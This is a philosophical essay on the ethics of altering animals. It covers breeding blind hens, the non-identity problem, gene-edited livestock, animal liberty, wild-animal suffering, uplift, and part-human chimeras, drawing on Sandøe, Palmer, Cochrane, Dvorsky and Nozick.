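Hens in cages can barely move, while those in large flocks have more room but may pull out each other's feathers and even eat each other. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) cites a review that found no housing system ideal for the birds. Blindness looked like a solution because, in an early study, blind hens did not peck each other and laid more eggs than sighted ones.

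In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson described a puzzle about breeding blind hens for crowded sheds. Doing so might reduce suffering, yet most people think it would be wrong. Thompson found that the arguments against it tended to be confused or to assume their own conclusion, while the leading theories of animal ethics seemed to permit it.

The small early study, *The effect of ’rc’ mutation on the performance of chickens* (Ali, 1983), compared blind and sighted hens for only two months, giving each bird either 1,000 or 2,000 square centimetres of space. The blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs, needed 44.1 grams less feed a day and kept more of their feathers, and crowding affected their performance less. Ali saw circumstantial evidence that they were under less stress, but according to Sandøe and colleagues, the published version found no physiological difference in stress.

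Later studies were less encouraging. In *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011) watched 20 blind chicks from a different line and 20 sighted ones for six weeks. The blind chicks kept an average of 43 centimetres from their nearest neighbour, compared with 28 for the sighted chicks, and were less likely to do the same thing at the same time. They walked in circles, pecked at the air and bumped into walls and each other. By six weeks they weighed 7.4% less. Blind chicks seemed less distressed than sighted ones when separated from their companions, probably because they had hardly been aware of them.

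Hocking, Haldane and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch*, found similar abnormal behaviour in blind adults, including birds that had hatched with some sight. Sandøe and colleagues report that nearly 30% of the chicks blind from hatching died in that experiment, compared with 4% of the sighted ones.

Sandøe and colleagues conclude that blind hens are unlikely to fare better on farms, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The chicks in the 2011 study had at least 2,500 square centimetres each, and the sighted ones were not tearing out each other's feathers. Collins and colleagues suggest that Ali's sighted hens may have suffered so much from each other that the blind hens were better off. Sighted hens in commercial sheds can suffer this way too, and none of these studies followed blind and sighted hens in a commercial shed for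 a whole laying life.

The type of blindness may also matter. *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear* (2026) uses the same line of chickens as Ali, and reports that the blind chicks quickly found their food and grew as heavy as sighted ones. After an experimenter held them on their backs, they also stayed frozen for less time, which normally indicates less fear. But the mutation that blinds these birds may also affect the brain, and could weaken the freezing response without reducing their fear.

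### If blindness did help

Suppose that breeders produced a line of blind hens that really did suffer less. The animal welfare scientist John Webster thinks examples like this show that welfare cannot be all that matters. Sandøe and colleagues set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If only welfare matters, any alteration that makes farm animals fare better is an improvement on current practice.
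2. Breeding blind hens would make laying hens fare better.
3. Breeding blind hens would not be an improvement on current practice.
4. So welfare is not all that matters.

They doubt premise 2 because of the poultry studies, and they also question premise 3. Someone can think breeding blind hens is the wrong choice and still admit it would be better than what farmers do now. Many people take this attitude to enriched cages, which add perches, a nest and somewhere to dust-bathe. These cages may be the least bad system available, but they may also discourage farmers from developing a good free-range one.

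Invented numbers can illustrate this objection. Suppose that a sighted hen's life in a crowded shed is worth −5 a year and a blind hen's −4, and that in ten years farmers will adopt a system in which a sighted hen's life is worth 1. For each place in the flock, switching to blind hens now gains 1 a year, or 10 in total. But if the switch delays the better system, each year of delay loses 5, the difference between −4 and 1. A delay of more than two years would make blind hens the worse choice, even for someone who cares only about welfare. Sandøe and colleagues rightly add that the objection holds only if the delay is likely, since hens don't benefit from a better system that is merely possible.

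Sandøe and colleagues also explain the widespread disgust without treating it as evidence of a moral wrong. Quick technical fixes for complicated biological problems usually fail, so people have good reason to distrust them. That reason would no longer apply if a particular fix worked and nothing better were available. They think opponents would then have to explain what is wrong with the fix, since rejecting it would leave more animals suffering.

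This assumes that intensive farming will continue, as Sandøe and colleagues acknowledge. An egg company that proposes blind hens as a remedy for crowding it causes is much like an owner who will give his cat away unless a vet declaws it. A welfare scientist who cannot change how the company keeps its hens has a better excuse for working on blind hens.

### An animal's nature

Webster himself proposes that people should respect an animal's telos, its basic biological and psychological nature, which he calls "the pigness of a pig". He took the idea from the philosopher Bernard Rollin, who argued that welfare includes living according to one's nature as well as being free of pain. On this view, a hen has an interest in scratching, nesting and stretching her wings because these behaviours are part of her nature.

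But Rollin did not think it wrong to change that nature. He wrote that "telos is not sacred" and that what matters is the interests an animal has because of it. He saw no moral problem with breeding hens to have different interests if this made them happier and did not harm people, other animals or the environment. His principle of conservation of welfare holds that altered animals should be no worse off than their parents would have been without the alteration. It forbids engineering mice to develop a painful disease unless scientists can prevent the extra suffering.

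The principle sensibly rules out alterations that add misery, but it sets a low standard for animals whose parents are already miserable. If the parents live in a crowded shed with welfare of −5, descendants in the same shed with welfare of −4.9 satisfy it. Rollin could answer that farmers must still meet whatever interests the new animals have. That separate requirement is much more demanding, and hardly any crowded shed would meet it, whether or not the hens could see.

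People who want to forbid disenhancement therefore need a stronger view than Rollin's. Some appeal to an animal's integrity, meaning its wholeness as a member of its species. On this view, a blind hen lacks something that hens should have, even if she never misses it. Sandøe and colleagues object that defenders of this view have not explained why an alteration should matter morally if it does not matter to the animal or to anyone else.

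One possible explanation is an objective-list theory on which seeing is good for a hen in itself. A blind hen's life would then contain less of what is good for her, even if she felt calm. Integrity is then part of welfare, so other gains can outweigh its loss. The theory also requires a list of what is good for hens, and the wild ancestor is a doubtful guide. Centuries of breeding have made the domestic hen very different from the jungle fowl. Few people would think breeders insulted her nature by undoing the changes that hurt her, though this would alter it, as would making her resistant to a disease.

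Desire theories of welfare give even less reason to object than hedonism does. If breeders remove a hen's desire to explore, she has no frustrated desire and seems to lose nothing. A hedonist can at least count as a loss the pleasure she would have had from exploring.

### Who is worse off?

Clare Palmer replied to Thompson in 2011 that the puzzle was deeper than he had suggested, because it is hard to identify anyone whom disenhancement harms. She applied the non-identity problem to animals. In the usual human example, a woman with a short illness knows that if she conceives now, her child will probably have a serious disability but a life worth living. If she waits three months, she can expect a healthy child. Most people think she should wait. But the child she conceives now could not have been born three months later, because a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child.

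The argument about hens runs in the same way:

1. To harm an animal is to make it worse off than it would otherwise have been.
2. If the breeder had chosen sighted parents, this blind hen would not have existed. Other hens would have lived in her place.
3. Her life is worth living, so existing is not worse for her than never existing.
4. So breeding her did not harm her.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary pedigree breeding. In *Does breeding a bulldog harm it*, Palmer considers dogs whose breed makes health problems unavoidable. A breeder could have produced a healthier puppy by crossing the bulldog's mother with another breed, but that puppy would have been a different dog.

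It also undermines the breeder's defence. If blindness did not make this hen worse off, it did not make her better off either, because she never had a sighted life for it to rescue her from. She also did not exist when the breeder chose her parents, so he cannot rely on the argument from incapacity and claim to have acted as her guardian, for her own good.

Rights do not easily solve the problem. Sandøe and colleagues accept that blinding a sighted hen would violate her rights if hens have any, but a hen bred blind never had sight to lose. Regan could condemn the farm for confining and killing her, but that objection would apply equally to a sighted hen.

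The argument does not apply to several kinds of alteration. Trimming a hen's beak can harm her, because she existed before the operation. A drug that blinds an embryo already growing in its egg can harm it for the same reason. Editing the genes of a fertilised egg is a less clear case. If an animal remains the same individual after a small change to its genome, as Kagan is inclined to think, the edit alters an animal that would have existed anyway, and may harm or benefit it. But farmers mostly buy the descendants of edited animals, and the choice of breeding stock usually affects which descendants exist.

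Premise 3 fails if the animal's life is so bad that it would have been better never to live, which may be true of many animals in crowded sheds. Premise 1 is also questionable. It seems odd that blinding an embryo with a drug wrongs the chick but breeding a blind chick wrongs nobody, if the two chicks live identical lives. A utilitarian can avoid this by saying that a world with happier hens is better, even if it is better for no particular hen. This also seems the most natural explanation of why the woman should wait, but it is harder to combine with the view that every wrong has a victim.

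The non-identity problem also does not excuse what people do to an animal after it is born. Nozick discusses the claim that people benefit farm animals by eating them, because the animals would not otherwise have existed. He imagines a couple who have a child to eat it when it is three, and who point out that they would not have had it otherwise. Once the child exists, it has claims against its parents, whatever their purpose in creating it. Nozick thinks animals may have weaker claims of the same sort. A farmer who bred a hen to live in a cage still has to justify putting her there.

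### Motives and domination

If nobody can identify a victim, the fault may lie with the breeders. Henschke argues in *Making sense of animal disenhancement* that people should judge the practice by the institutions it would serve. A meat company would fund the research to produce or earn more while attracting less criticism, so in Henschke's view the reduction in suffering is not the project's justification.

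Schultz-Bergin replies in *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* that the people who work for a company need not share its motive. A scientist may want only to help pigs, though the company may limit her to projects that keep it in business. Closing the industry might help pigs far more, but she does not have that option. This is a good defence of the scientist, but it also shows how little her good intentions can do, because the company decides which of her results to use.

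*Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* (Murphy and Kabasenche, 2018) draws on feminist criticism of the "logic of domination", the assumption that being superior entitles one group to subordinate another. The paper compares disenhancement with lobotomy, which surgeons performed on about 60,000 Americans between 1936 and 1956. Lobotomy calmed many distressed patients by damaging their ability to think and feel, and often made them easier to manage. About 60% of the patients were women, although state hospitals held more men.

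The comparison with lobotomy is most useful as a warning. People who profit from a patient's calmness, and who also decide whether she needs calming, are likely to overestimate the benefit to her. But a lobotomy takes away abilities the patient already has, and Palmer's argument shows why this differs from breeding an animal that never had them.

Murphy and Kabasenche also worry about how far disenhancement would go. Pigs bred without tails cannot have their tails bitten, but they still want to root and chew, and crowded pens still prevent them. To be sure of removing the suffering, engineers might have to remove nearly all of the animal's mind. Philosophers have imagined the result as "football birds", living things without a working brain that turn nutrients into eggs. Murphy and Kabasenche think this would destroy any relationship between farmers and their animals, a relationship that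 can be good for both.

A football bird could not suffer, so on most views it would have no moral standing, and producing it would be much like growing meat in a tank. It is odd to call that the worst outcome for animals if the alternative is billions of frightened ones. Many farmers with large sheds also have little relationship with individual hens to lose. Murphy and Kabasenche have a stronger objection to the half-measures, which leave animals able to suffer while giving consumers a reason to stop worrying about them.

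One such half-measure is to remove the unpleasantness of pain. Schultz-Bergin describes a proposal by the philosopher Adam Shriver, based on experiments in which scientists disabled particular genes in mice. The mice still detected pain but seemed not to mind it. Shriver argued that farmers should replace their livestock with animals altered in this way. Schultz-Bergin points out that many animals might suffer in failed attempts to create such livestock, and that pain protects animals from injury. The altered animals might also still feel fear, boredom and loneliness.

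### Contentment by design

Nozick, who raised the example of contented "natural slaves", also asked whether domesticating animals had been something like breeding such slaves. He left the question open.

Breeding humans to love serving their owners would be objectionable even if they were satisfied, so satisfaction is not enough. A slave's contentment shows only how he feels. It does not give his owner permission, because valid consent requires that the slave could have refused, and the breeder designed him never to want to. The owner cannot base his authority on a willingness he had the breeder create, just as Anna could not base hers on the emergency she caused at the pond.

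Parents also shape what their children want, and a woman raised to love music can still consent to joining an orchestra. She can also come to hate it and leave. The breeder of slaves has tried to remove that possibility, and the slaves' agreement means less the more completely he succeeds.

If Pepper and Healey are correct, animals cannot waive their rights, so their satisfaction never amounts to consent. It can still count as assent, and it matters for their welfare. Many generations of breeding have made dogs fond of human company, but a dog that jumps happily into the car still wants to go. It would be silly to ignore that desire because humans helped to produce it. The dog's eagerness is a good reason to take it along, but does not settle whether people should have bred an animal so dependent on them.

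Breeding can also make assent harder to recognise. Murphy and Kabasenche mention breeders who judge how calm cattle are by how fast they leave a restraining frame, but an animal may be slow for other reasons. Breeders who select for quiet behaviour may end up with "stoic" animals that feel as much fear or pain as before but no longer show it. Their apparent contentment would then not be evidence of welfare, let alone of assent.

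Domestication only partly fits Nozick's description. The first people to keep wolves or wild cattle could not have planned what their descendants would become, and tameness let some animals live among humans with less fear. But later breeders have mostly selected farm animals for output. They have not even made modern meat chickens contented, since the birds grow so fast that many become lame.

The example of the slaves also reveals a problem for the argument from lower status. If that argument is sound, a breeder could simplify the minds of one generation, then use the lower status he had created to justify simplifying the next still further. A defender of hierarchy can't prevent this just by judging each change by the status of the animals alive before it, because those animals lose nothing if the change affects only which animals come into existence. To block the process, the defender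 needs a reason to care what kinds of minds exist that doesn't depend on the status of the beings that have them.

### Edits that farmers could use

Most of the edits closest to use on farms are much less drastic than blindness. According to Murphy and Kabasenche, the company Recombinetics reported in 2016 that it had edited dairy cattle to grow no horns. Farmers commonly burn or cut off the horns of dairy calves, a painful procedure that edited calves avoid. The edit copies a variant that some beef cattle have naturally. In 2019, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates edited livestock, found that the editing had also accidentally left bacterial DNA in the cattle, including antibiotic resistance genes.

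In 2022 the agency decided that two beef cattle edited to have short, slick coats, which help them cope with heat, posed a low enough risk to be sold for food without full approval. In 2025 it approved pigs that the breeding company PIC had edited to resist the PRRS virus, which causes breathing trouble, miscarriages and the deaths of many piglets. The edit removes part of a protein that the virus uses to infect the pig's cells.

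A useful way to distinguish these edits from disenhancement is to compare how an altered animal and an ordinary animal of its kind would fare at a well-run sanctuary. An edit that helps there is good for the animal, while one that helps only in a crowded shed makes bad conditions more tolerable.

| Alteration | In a crowded shed or pen | On a good sanctuary |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs that resist PRRS | Better | Better, if the virus reaches them |
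| Cattle with slick coats | Better in hot weather | Better in hot weather, perhaps worse in cold |
| Cattle without horns | Better, if the farmer would otherwise remove them | Little difference, perhaps slightly worse |
| Pigs without tails | Fewer bites, but the same frustration | No benefit |
| Pigs that do not mind pain | Perhaps better | Probably worse, because they would ignore injuries |
| Hens bred blind | Disputed | Worse |

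These comparisons are between different animals, so they don't imply that an edit rescues any one pig from a worse life. They also show why hornless cattle are a borderline case. The edit spares calves from having their horns burned off, which farmers do partly because horned cattle injure each other in close quarters. But unlike a blind hen, a hornless cow loses little that she would use even in a good field, so the edit is easy to defend while farmers still keep cattle in close quarters.

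An edit can pass the sanctuary test and still have bad effects on farms. Disease helps limit how closely farmers can pack pigs together, so resistance to PRRS might lead some farmers to give each pig less space. The American review considered whether the edit worked and was safe for the pigs and for people who ate them, and left pen size to other rules. To preserve the benefit for the pigs, a government could allow farmers to use the edit only if they did not reduce the space for each animal.

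## May animals be controlled or enhanced for their own good?

A rule against crowding disease-resistant pigs would still leave them in pens. Whether penning a healthy, comfortable pig wrongs it depends on whether freedom is good for the pig in itself or only as a means to other things, such as exercise and company. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane thinks it is only a means. If he is right, humans may control most animals a great deal, as long as they do it well.

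### An interest in liberty

Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, first asks why liberty matters to people. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman has a pleasant life, but he does not know that it is a television programme and that his wife and friends are actors. Cochrane also imagines a slave whose upbringing has left her wanting only to serve her master. Truman is happy and the slave gets what she wants, yet most people think both would be better off free. Cochrane's explanation is that they are autonomous, which means that they can form their own idea of a good life, revise it and pursue it. His argument about animals then runs roughly as follows:

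1. Control by others is bad in itself only for a being that can form, revise and pursue its own idea of a good life.
2. Most animals cannot do this.
3. So control harms most animals only if it leads to something else that is bad for them, such as pain, boredom or frustration.

Cochrane thinks that training a horse for show-jumping harms it only if it suffers. Raising a girl to be a gymnast and nothing else takes away her chance to choose another life, but a horse never had that choice. Regan pointed out that animals have preferences and act on them, which is a simpler kind of autonomy. Cochrane replies that a well-kept dog can act on its preferences without being free.

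Cochrane's conclusion still rules out much of what people do to animals. Polar bears and elephants need a lot of space, so very small enclosures are bound to frustrate them, and intensive farms cause suffering in many other ways. Great apes, whales and dolphins may be autonomous, so as a precaution he would ban zoos and laboratories from keeping them.

Other philosophers think freedom is good for animals because it lets them live as is natural for their species. Cochrane answers that a stag who fights for mates may be a better example of a stag, but if he loses and is badly wounded, he has not had a better life. This is convincing, and it also counts against assuming that wild animals must be well off because they are free.

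Premise 1 also applies to infants and to people with severe cognitive disabilities. Cochrane accepts this, and observes that putting a baby in a nappy doesn't violate her liberty. He adds that people may not use such humans in harmful ways, or ordinarily against the wishes of their guardians. But a pet's only guardian is usually the owner who wants to use it, so the pet lacks a safeguard that Cochrane thinks these humans should have.

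Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, grants for the sake of argument that freedom is only a means to other goods. Even then, keepers may not be able to replace freedom by supplying those goods directly, because they often do not know what the goods are. An animal's wants change as it grows, and a rule for all pet cats has to suit cats that have different tastes and cannot explain what they would like.

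Having some control also seems to protect animals from despair. Schmidt describes a 1967 experiment in which two groups of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one group could stop them, by pressing a panel. Those dogs recovered quickly, while the others later showed signs of "learned helplessness", a tendency to give up even when escape is possible.

Schmidt gives the example of Tommy, a dog in Santiago. A family fed him, but he came and went as he pleased, visited the neighbours, barked at passing cars and sometimes walked Schmidt home from the top of the street. A keeper trying to provide all this indoors would have had to know in advance that Tommy liked it. But a dog roaming near traffic may be run over, and Schmidt accepts that safety can sometimes outweigh freedom.

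Schmidt weakens the policy that Cochrane draws from his argument, but not the argument itself. Inspectors who look only for known causes of suffering will miss unknown ones, so anyone who confines an animal should have to show that it gains enough to make up for what it might be losing.

### Citizens and sovereigns

In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka base animals' political rights on their relations with humans. They argue that domesticated animals are fellow citizens, because humans brought them into a shared society, and should even have public health care. They see wild animals as more like foreign peoples, with a right to their own territory.

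A citizen that depends on others can still direct much of its own life with their help. Donaldson and Kymlicka's *Political Animals* describes sanctuaries where staff watch how former farm animals use the space and whom they spend time with, then change the place to suit them, perhaps by digging a larger pond or planting more trees. Humans still decide what a cow's behaviour means and whether they can afford the pond, but they use that control to widen the animal's choices, which is very different from training a horse to jump fences.

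Donaldson and Kymlicka object to making animals dependent on humans, and to treating them as dependent where they can manage for themselves. Both objections count against managing wild animals. They argue for wild sovereignty on the grounds that all the animals in a region rely on the same habitat and face the same threat from human settlement, and that a right to the territory would protect them. This argument doesn't require lions and gazelles to form a community. Humans would have to stop building roads and extracting resources there, but they could still treat animals injured by traffic, fight a plague or distract a lion that was about to strike.

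### Suffering in the wild

Most wild animals die young. Suppose a pair of frogs produces 2,000 tadpoles over their lifetime and the population stays the same size. On average, two survive to replace their parents and the other 1,998 die before they can. Nobody knows how much a tadpole feels, but the same pattern holds for many fish and, less severely, for birds and mammals. The philosopher Oscar Horta calls life in the wild a permanent humanitarian catastrophe.

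Several philosophers want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. McMahan argued in a 2010 newspaper essay that people would have reason to replace meat-eating species with plant-eating ones if they could do so without causing more harm than good. David Pearce, who hopes to abolish suffering in all sentient life, proposes controlling wild animals' fertility and altering predators' genes so that they no longer hunt. Kyle Johannsen recommends research into gene editing, including gene drives. These make nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit an edited gene, so that the change spreads through a wild population.

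Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that safety is not all that matters. Nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to reduce its murder rate, they argue, because Hondurans have an interest in running their own lives. But most Hondurans survive childhood, whereas a tadpole that a fish eats on its second day never gets to run its own life. If all but two in every 2,000 Honduran children died young, few people would think that respect for self-government required neighbouring countries to stand by.

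Donaldson and Kymlicka concede that many animals in species with huge numbers of young have little chance of a flourishing life. But they think ending predation would mean keeping predators and prey apart, which would turn the world into a zoo and take away the freedom of the animals that do flourish. This is a good objection to permanent supervision, but it is weaker against a contraceptive, or a genetic change that leaves the next generation to live as it likes.

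Our ignorance of the consequences is a stronger reason to hold back. Cochrane, who is open to "benign interference", warns that prey freed from predators may multiply and crowd out other species, which then suffer instead. Gene drives are especially risky because an edited animal can cross a border and breed, and it may be impossible to remove the gene from the population afterwards. Schmidt would allow interference that greatly improved animals' lives, but only if the evidence was good enough to overcome a presumption in favour of leaving them free.

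These proposals also differ in which animals they benefit. Sterilising a lioness so that her line dies out would help zebras and perhaps harm her. A guardian acting only for her could not approve it, and the same is true of neutering strays to spare future kittens. Regan and Korsgaard would reject sacrificing the lioness's interests for the zebras', even though no human benefits.

Fertility control is easier to defend when the treated animal gains too. On Assateague Island, off the east coast of the United States, rangers have darted wild mares with a contraceptive vaccine since the 1990s. Treated mares have tended to live longer, apparently because pregnancy and nursing are exhausting, and a smaller herd leaves more grazing for each horse. The vaccine wears off, so the rangers can stop if it causes trouble, such as mares that keep coming into season and attracting stallions. Small trials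 like this could teach people something about helping wild animals before anyone tries to redesign a species.

### The case for uplift

Some people want to go far beyond relieving animals' pain and "uplift" them, which means raising their intelligence, usually to about the human level. No one can do this yet, but Dvorsky argues in *All Together Now* (2006) that people will have a duty to uplift the cleverest species once they can. The bioethicist Sarah Chan asked in 2009 whether the usual reasons for enhancing humans also apply to animals. If a better memory is worth giving to a child because it would benefit her, a unitarian can't dismiss the same benefit to a chimpanzee because of its species.

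Magaña and Paez offer a political reason for uplifting animals. Animals cannot organise, say how they see their own interests or hold politicians to account, so they are vulnerable to serious harm from human decisions. Humans could appoint representatives for them, but Magaña and Paez think uplifted animals might protect themselves better. They conclude that people would have an obligation to uplift animals politically, though other considerations could outweigh it.

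Animals need protection from voters who eat them, but those voters could also stop harming them, which would require no surgery or gene editing. Altering a pig so that it can survive the political decisions humans make resembles blinding a hen so that she can survive a crowded shed. Although the pig would gain abilities, in both cases humans would be altering the animal they harm because they had not changed their own behavior.

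Dvorsky relies mainly on John Rawls's thought experiment about fair rules. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or intelligence. Dvorsky extends it:

1. The veil should hide the choosers' species as well.
2. Choosers who do not know their place will want to make the worst position as good as possible.
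3. To be an ape, elephant or dolphin in an advanced human civilisation is one of the worst positions.
4. So the choosers would agree to uplift such animals if they could.
5. So humans may assume that these animals consent.

The choosers might reasonably prefer a rule that forbade humans from capturing apes or destroying their forests. This would greatly improve an ape's position without altering the ape. If the choosers cared most about the worst position, they would probably start with caged hens or the tadpoles, which are worse off than most dolphins.

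The last step of Dvorsky's argument fails even if the others hold. A chooser behind the veil reasons like a human and fears losing that ability, but a chimpanzee does not miss an ability it never had. Dvorsky's inference is similar to the New Jersey court's reasoning when it asked what a woman with Down's syndrome would decide if she were competent. This kind of reasoning may help a guardian think about what is good for an animal, but the animal has not agreed to anything.

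Dvorsky also compares uplift with the spread of human culture. In 2006 nearly 80 Nukak, members of a nomadic people in Colombia, left the jungle and asked to join the society outside. They told reporters they were delighted with the pots, matches and shoes. But the Nukak asked to come, and could compare the two ways of life for themselves. Dvorsky's other example is the European colonisation of the Americas, which he calls traumatic. This example is more worrying because it shows how readily a powerful group assumes that others would be better off living as it does.

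Critics say uplift measures animals by a human standard. Dvorsky answers that the standard is intelligence, not humanity, since he wants humans to move beyond their present limits too. This doesn't remove the problem, because a dolphin may have little use for the kind of intelligence humans prize. He also suggests seeing great apes as disabled humans. A woman who cannot speak may struggle in a society built for speakers, but a chimpanzee living in a forest with other chimpanzees has no such difficulty. It is also unclear whether greater intelligence would make the chimpanzee happier, especially if no other chimpanzee had it.

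Teaching is a gentler alternative to altering an animal's brain, which the animal could not undo. Dvorsky describes a centre in Iowa that moved eight bonobos into an 18-room house in 2005. They could watch the front door on a camera, choose whom to let in and communicate using more than 250 symbols on touch screens. A bonobo that is bored with the symbols can walk away from the screen.

### Would the same animal survive?

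If scientists edited an embryo's genes or chose its parents, no ordinary chimpanzee would lose its former life, but the non-identity problem might arise. If they altered an adult, it might be hard to say that the same chimpanzee still existed to benefit. Dvorsky admits that an uplifted animal would be, for practical purposes, a new person. But he thinks it would keep a sense of itself as long as it kept its memories, much as a woman does who remembers her childhood.

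If an individual is a living organism, the same chimpanzee survives uplift, since its body never stops living. But survival may not be enough to make uplift good for the animal. In his work on killing, McMahan argues that a being's present interest in its future depends partly on how closely memories, desires and character connect its present mind to its later one.

As an invented example, suppose that a chimpanzee can expect 40 units of well-being from an ordinary future, with a connection of 0.8, or 100 units from an uplifted future, with a connection of 0.2. Its present interest is 40 × 0.8 = 32 in the ordinary future and 100 × 0.2 = 20 in the uplifted one. A utilitarian who counted only total well-being would uplift it, but a guardian who accepted McMahan's view and acted for the chimpanzee as it is now would not.

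Gradual uplift would strengthen the connection between each stage and the next, though the chimpanzee at the start might still have little in common with the person at the end. A baby may also have little in common with the adult she becomes. But a baby who never develops will depend on others all her life, while an ordinary adult chimpanzee can already live well.

### Asking afterwards

Dvorsky has a more practical suggestion, which he calls "uplift sampling". Scientists would uplift a few animals and ask them whether the change was desirable. These animals could then speak for the rest of their species.

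An altered animal's later approval would not be consent, because consent has to come before the act. It could only be evidence that the change had done the animal good, and it would be weak evidence if the change had also shaped the animal's standards. For example, an ape given a human love of conversation will probably be glad that it can talk.

Suppose that 95% of uplifted apes would approve if uplift had been good for them, and that 90% would approve even if it had been bad. A scientist who began by thinking good and bad outcomes equally likely, and then heard one ape approve, should become only 51% confident that uplift was good. If the ape disapproved instead, her confidence should fall to 33%. She would learn more from a complaint than from praise, because the ape would be complaining despite having a mind designed to approve.

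Human cases support the same conclusion. Many people are glad they received cochlear implants as babies, and many others are glad they grew up deaf. People tend to value the lives they have, so a parent cannot settle the choice by predicting that the child will be glad of it.

Dvorsky does not always accept an altered animal's approval as a justification for altering it. He condemns engineering animals to do dangerous or demeaning work without minding it, though these "happy slaves", like Nozick's contented ones, would approve if asked. He can say that uplift adds abilities while such engineering removes them, but then the added abilities justify uplift, and the animals' approval adds little to the justification.

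Scientists could make the answers more informative. They might improve an animal's memory and reasoning without changing its tastes, and let someone outside the project interview it. They would also have to count the animals that died or suffered brain damage in failed attempts, since interviewing only the successes would make the programme look far less harmful than it was. Even a fair survey would show only what uplifted animals thought. An uplifted ape could describe its old life better than any human, but it would no longer want the same things as the apes it was speaking for.

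### Part-human animals

Scientists who make chimeras may change an animal's moral status without intending to uplift it. A chimera is an animal with cells from more than one embryo or individual, sometimes from different species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human/Non-Human Chimeras*, researchers commonly make mouse chimeras by putting stem cells from one mouse embryo into another. Putting human cells into an animal embryo might one day produce organs for transplant. Scientists also use animals with human brain cells to study conditions such as Alzheimer's disease.

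*A framework for the ethical assessment of chimeric animal research* explains that chimeric brains resemble human brains more closely than those of ordinary animal models do, and that many of the experiments would be too invasive to perform on living people. A closer resemblance may make an experiment more useful, but it may also strengthen the animal's claim against taking part.

*Response to the ISSCR guidelines on human–animal chimera research* cites a 2013 study in which mice with human glial cells, which support and regulate neurons, did better than ordinary mice on tests of learning and memory. These mice were still far from having human minds. A committee of the International Society for Stem Cell Research set aside the worry about moral status because it saw little chance of such a large change in the near future.

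In 2005, the philosopher Robert Streiffer described the moral problem that would arise if human cells gave a laboratory monkey the capacities that confer full moral status. Gaining these capacities might not be bad for the monkey, but the laboratory would probably go on treating it as a monkey, and that treatment would be wrong. *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras* similarly concludes that killing such an animal or experimenting on it without its consent would be morally equivalent to doing the same to a human.

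Philosophers disagree about what has changed. For Kagan, the monkey might move to a higher level of moral status. A unitarian would say its pain always counted fully, but it now has more to lose. Setiya, who thinks being human is what matters, would have to decide whether a monkey with some human neurons is human, and it is hard to see how counting the neurons could answer that.

If the monkey could understand the experiment, researchers would need its consent and would have to stop if it refused. If it had only the understanding of a small child, they would owe it at least the protections children have in research, which would rule out most invasive brain studies. The laboratory would also owe it a home and company, because it had created a being that might not fit in with either monkeys or people.

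*Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* quotes a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Baldwin called the "Great Ape Test". Baldwin thinks scientists should hold off if altered monkeys begin to acquire abilities like those of chimpanzees. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to make more such monkeys, but it doesn't settle what to do with those that have already changed. Laboratories commonly kill animals when a study ends, and doing so here could be the worst wrong in the project.

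It is not clear that we can safely ignore ordinary animals either. *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras* argues that anyone who would hesitate to farm part-human pigs, because the animals might have a higher moral status than we realise, should be equally cautious about ordinary pigs. To justify treating the two differently, they would have to name a morally important feature that the chimeras might develop and that ordinary pigs certainly lack. That would be very hard, because we know so little about what it is like to be a pig.

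## Could any being count for more than a human?

A monkey that gained a human mind might also gain a human's moral status. By the same reasoning, a being with a far better mind than ours might have a higher moral status than we do. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks whether beings from another galaxy could stand to humans as people usually think humans stand to animals. He also asks whether, if they could, it would be right for them to use humans whenever this did more good than harm.

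### Safe from each other but not from above

Nozick imagines a scale with every organism on it, and describes three statuses that a being might have:

- Status 1: nobody may sacrifice or harm it for the sake of any other organism.
- Status 2: others may sacrifice or harm it only for the sake of beings higher on the scale, not for beings at its own level.
- Status 3: others may sacrifice or harm it for the sake of beings at its own level or higher.

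People who accept "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" put animals in status 3 and assume that humans have status 1. Nozick wonders whether humans might have status 2 instead. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy man for his organs. She may not do this under either status if the patients are humans or dogs, because neither status allows a human to be sacrificed for beings at or below his own level. The two views disagree only if the patients rank above him, as beings from another galaxy might.

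No surgeon has ever had such patients. Nozick concludes that both views fit every case people have actually faced, so we can't tell which view is true from our judgements about those cases. Someone who firmly believes that it is always wrong to use a human being might have evidence only for the narrower belief that it is wrong to use one human for the sake of another.

If humans have status 2, this also affects what they may do to each other. It would be wrong for a woman to sacrifice her neighbour for her own benefit, but she might be allowed to hand him over to the visitors for theirs.

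Nozick also imagines how the visitors might defend their claim. As children, they pass through every stage of moral development that psychologists have identified in humans, and then fourteen more. They say that once they are morally mature, they can see that it is right to sacrifice humans for the visitors' well-being, or at least to preserve the visitors' higher capacities. They cannot explain the reasoning to creatures as primitive as humans. Nozick doesn't say whether humans should believe them. Humans know that they can be wrong about morality, so they can't simply dismiss the visitors' view. But a later stage is not always better, and Nozick points out that people reach senility only after passing through other stages.

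### Is there anything above a person?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher status than a person. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he treats personhood as a threshold. On his account, a person can act on reasons, hold others accountable and answer to them in turn. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, quotes the main parts of Buchanan's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

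1. All beings that have the capacities sufficient for being a person have the same moral status.
2. A person whose capacities improve, through drugs or gene editing for example, still has those capacities.
3. So she has the same moral status as before, however much she improves.

Premise 1 explains why ordinary adults are equals even though some reason much better than others. But it also assumes that nothing above the threshold can raise a being's status, and people who think some beings could have a higher status than humans deny this. Buchanan challenges them to say what the next threshold would be. He admits that failing to imagine one does not prove it impossible, but he finds the idea unconvincing until someone describes it.

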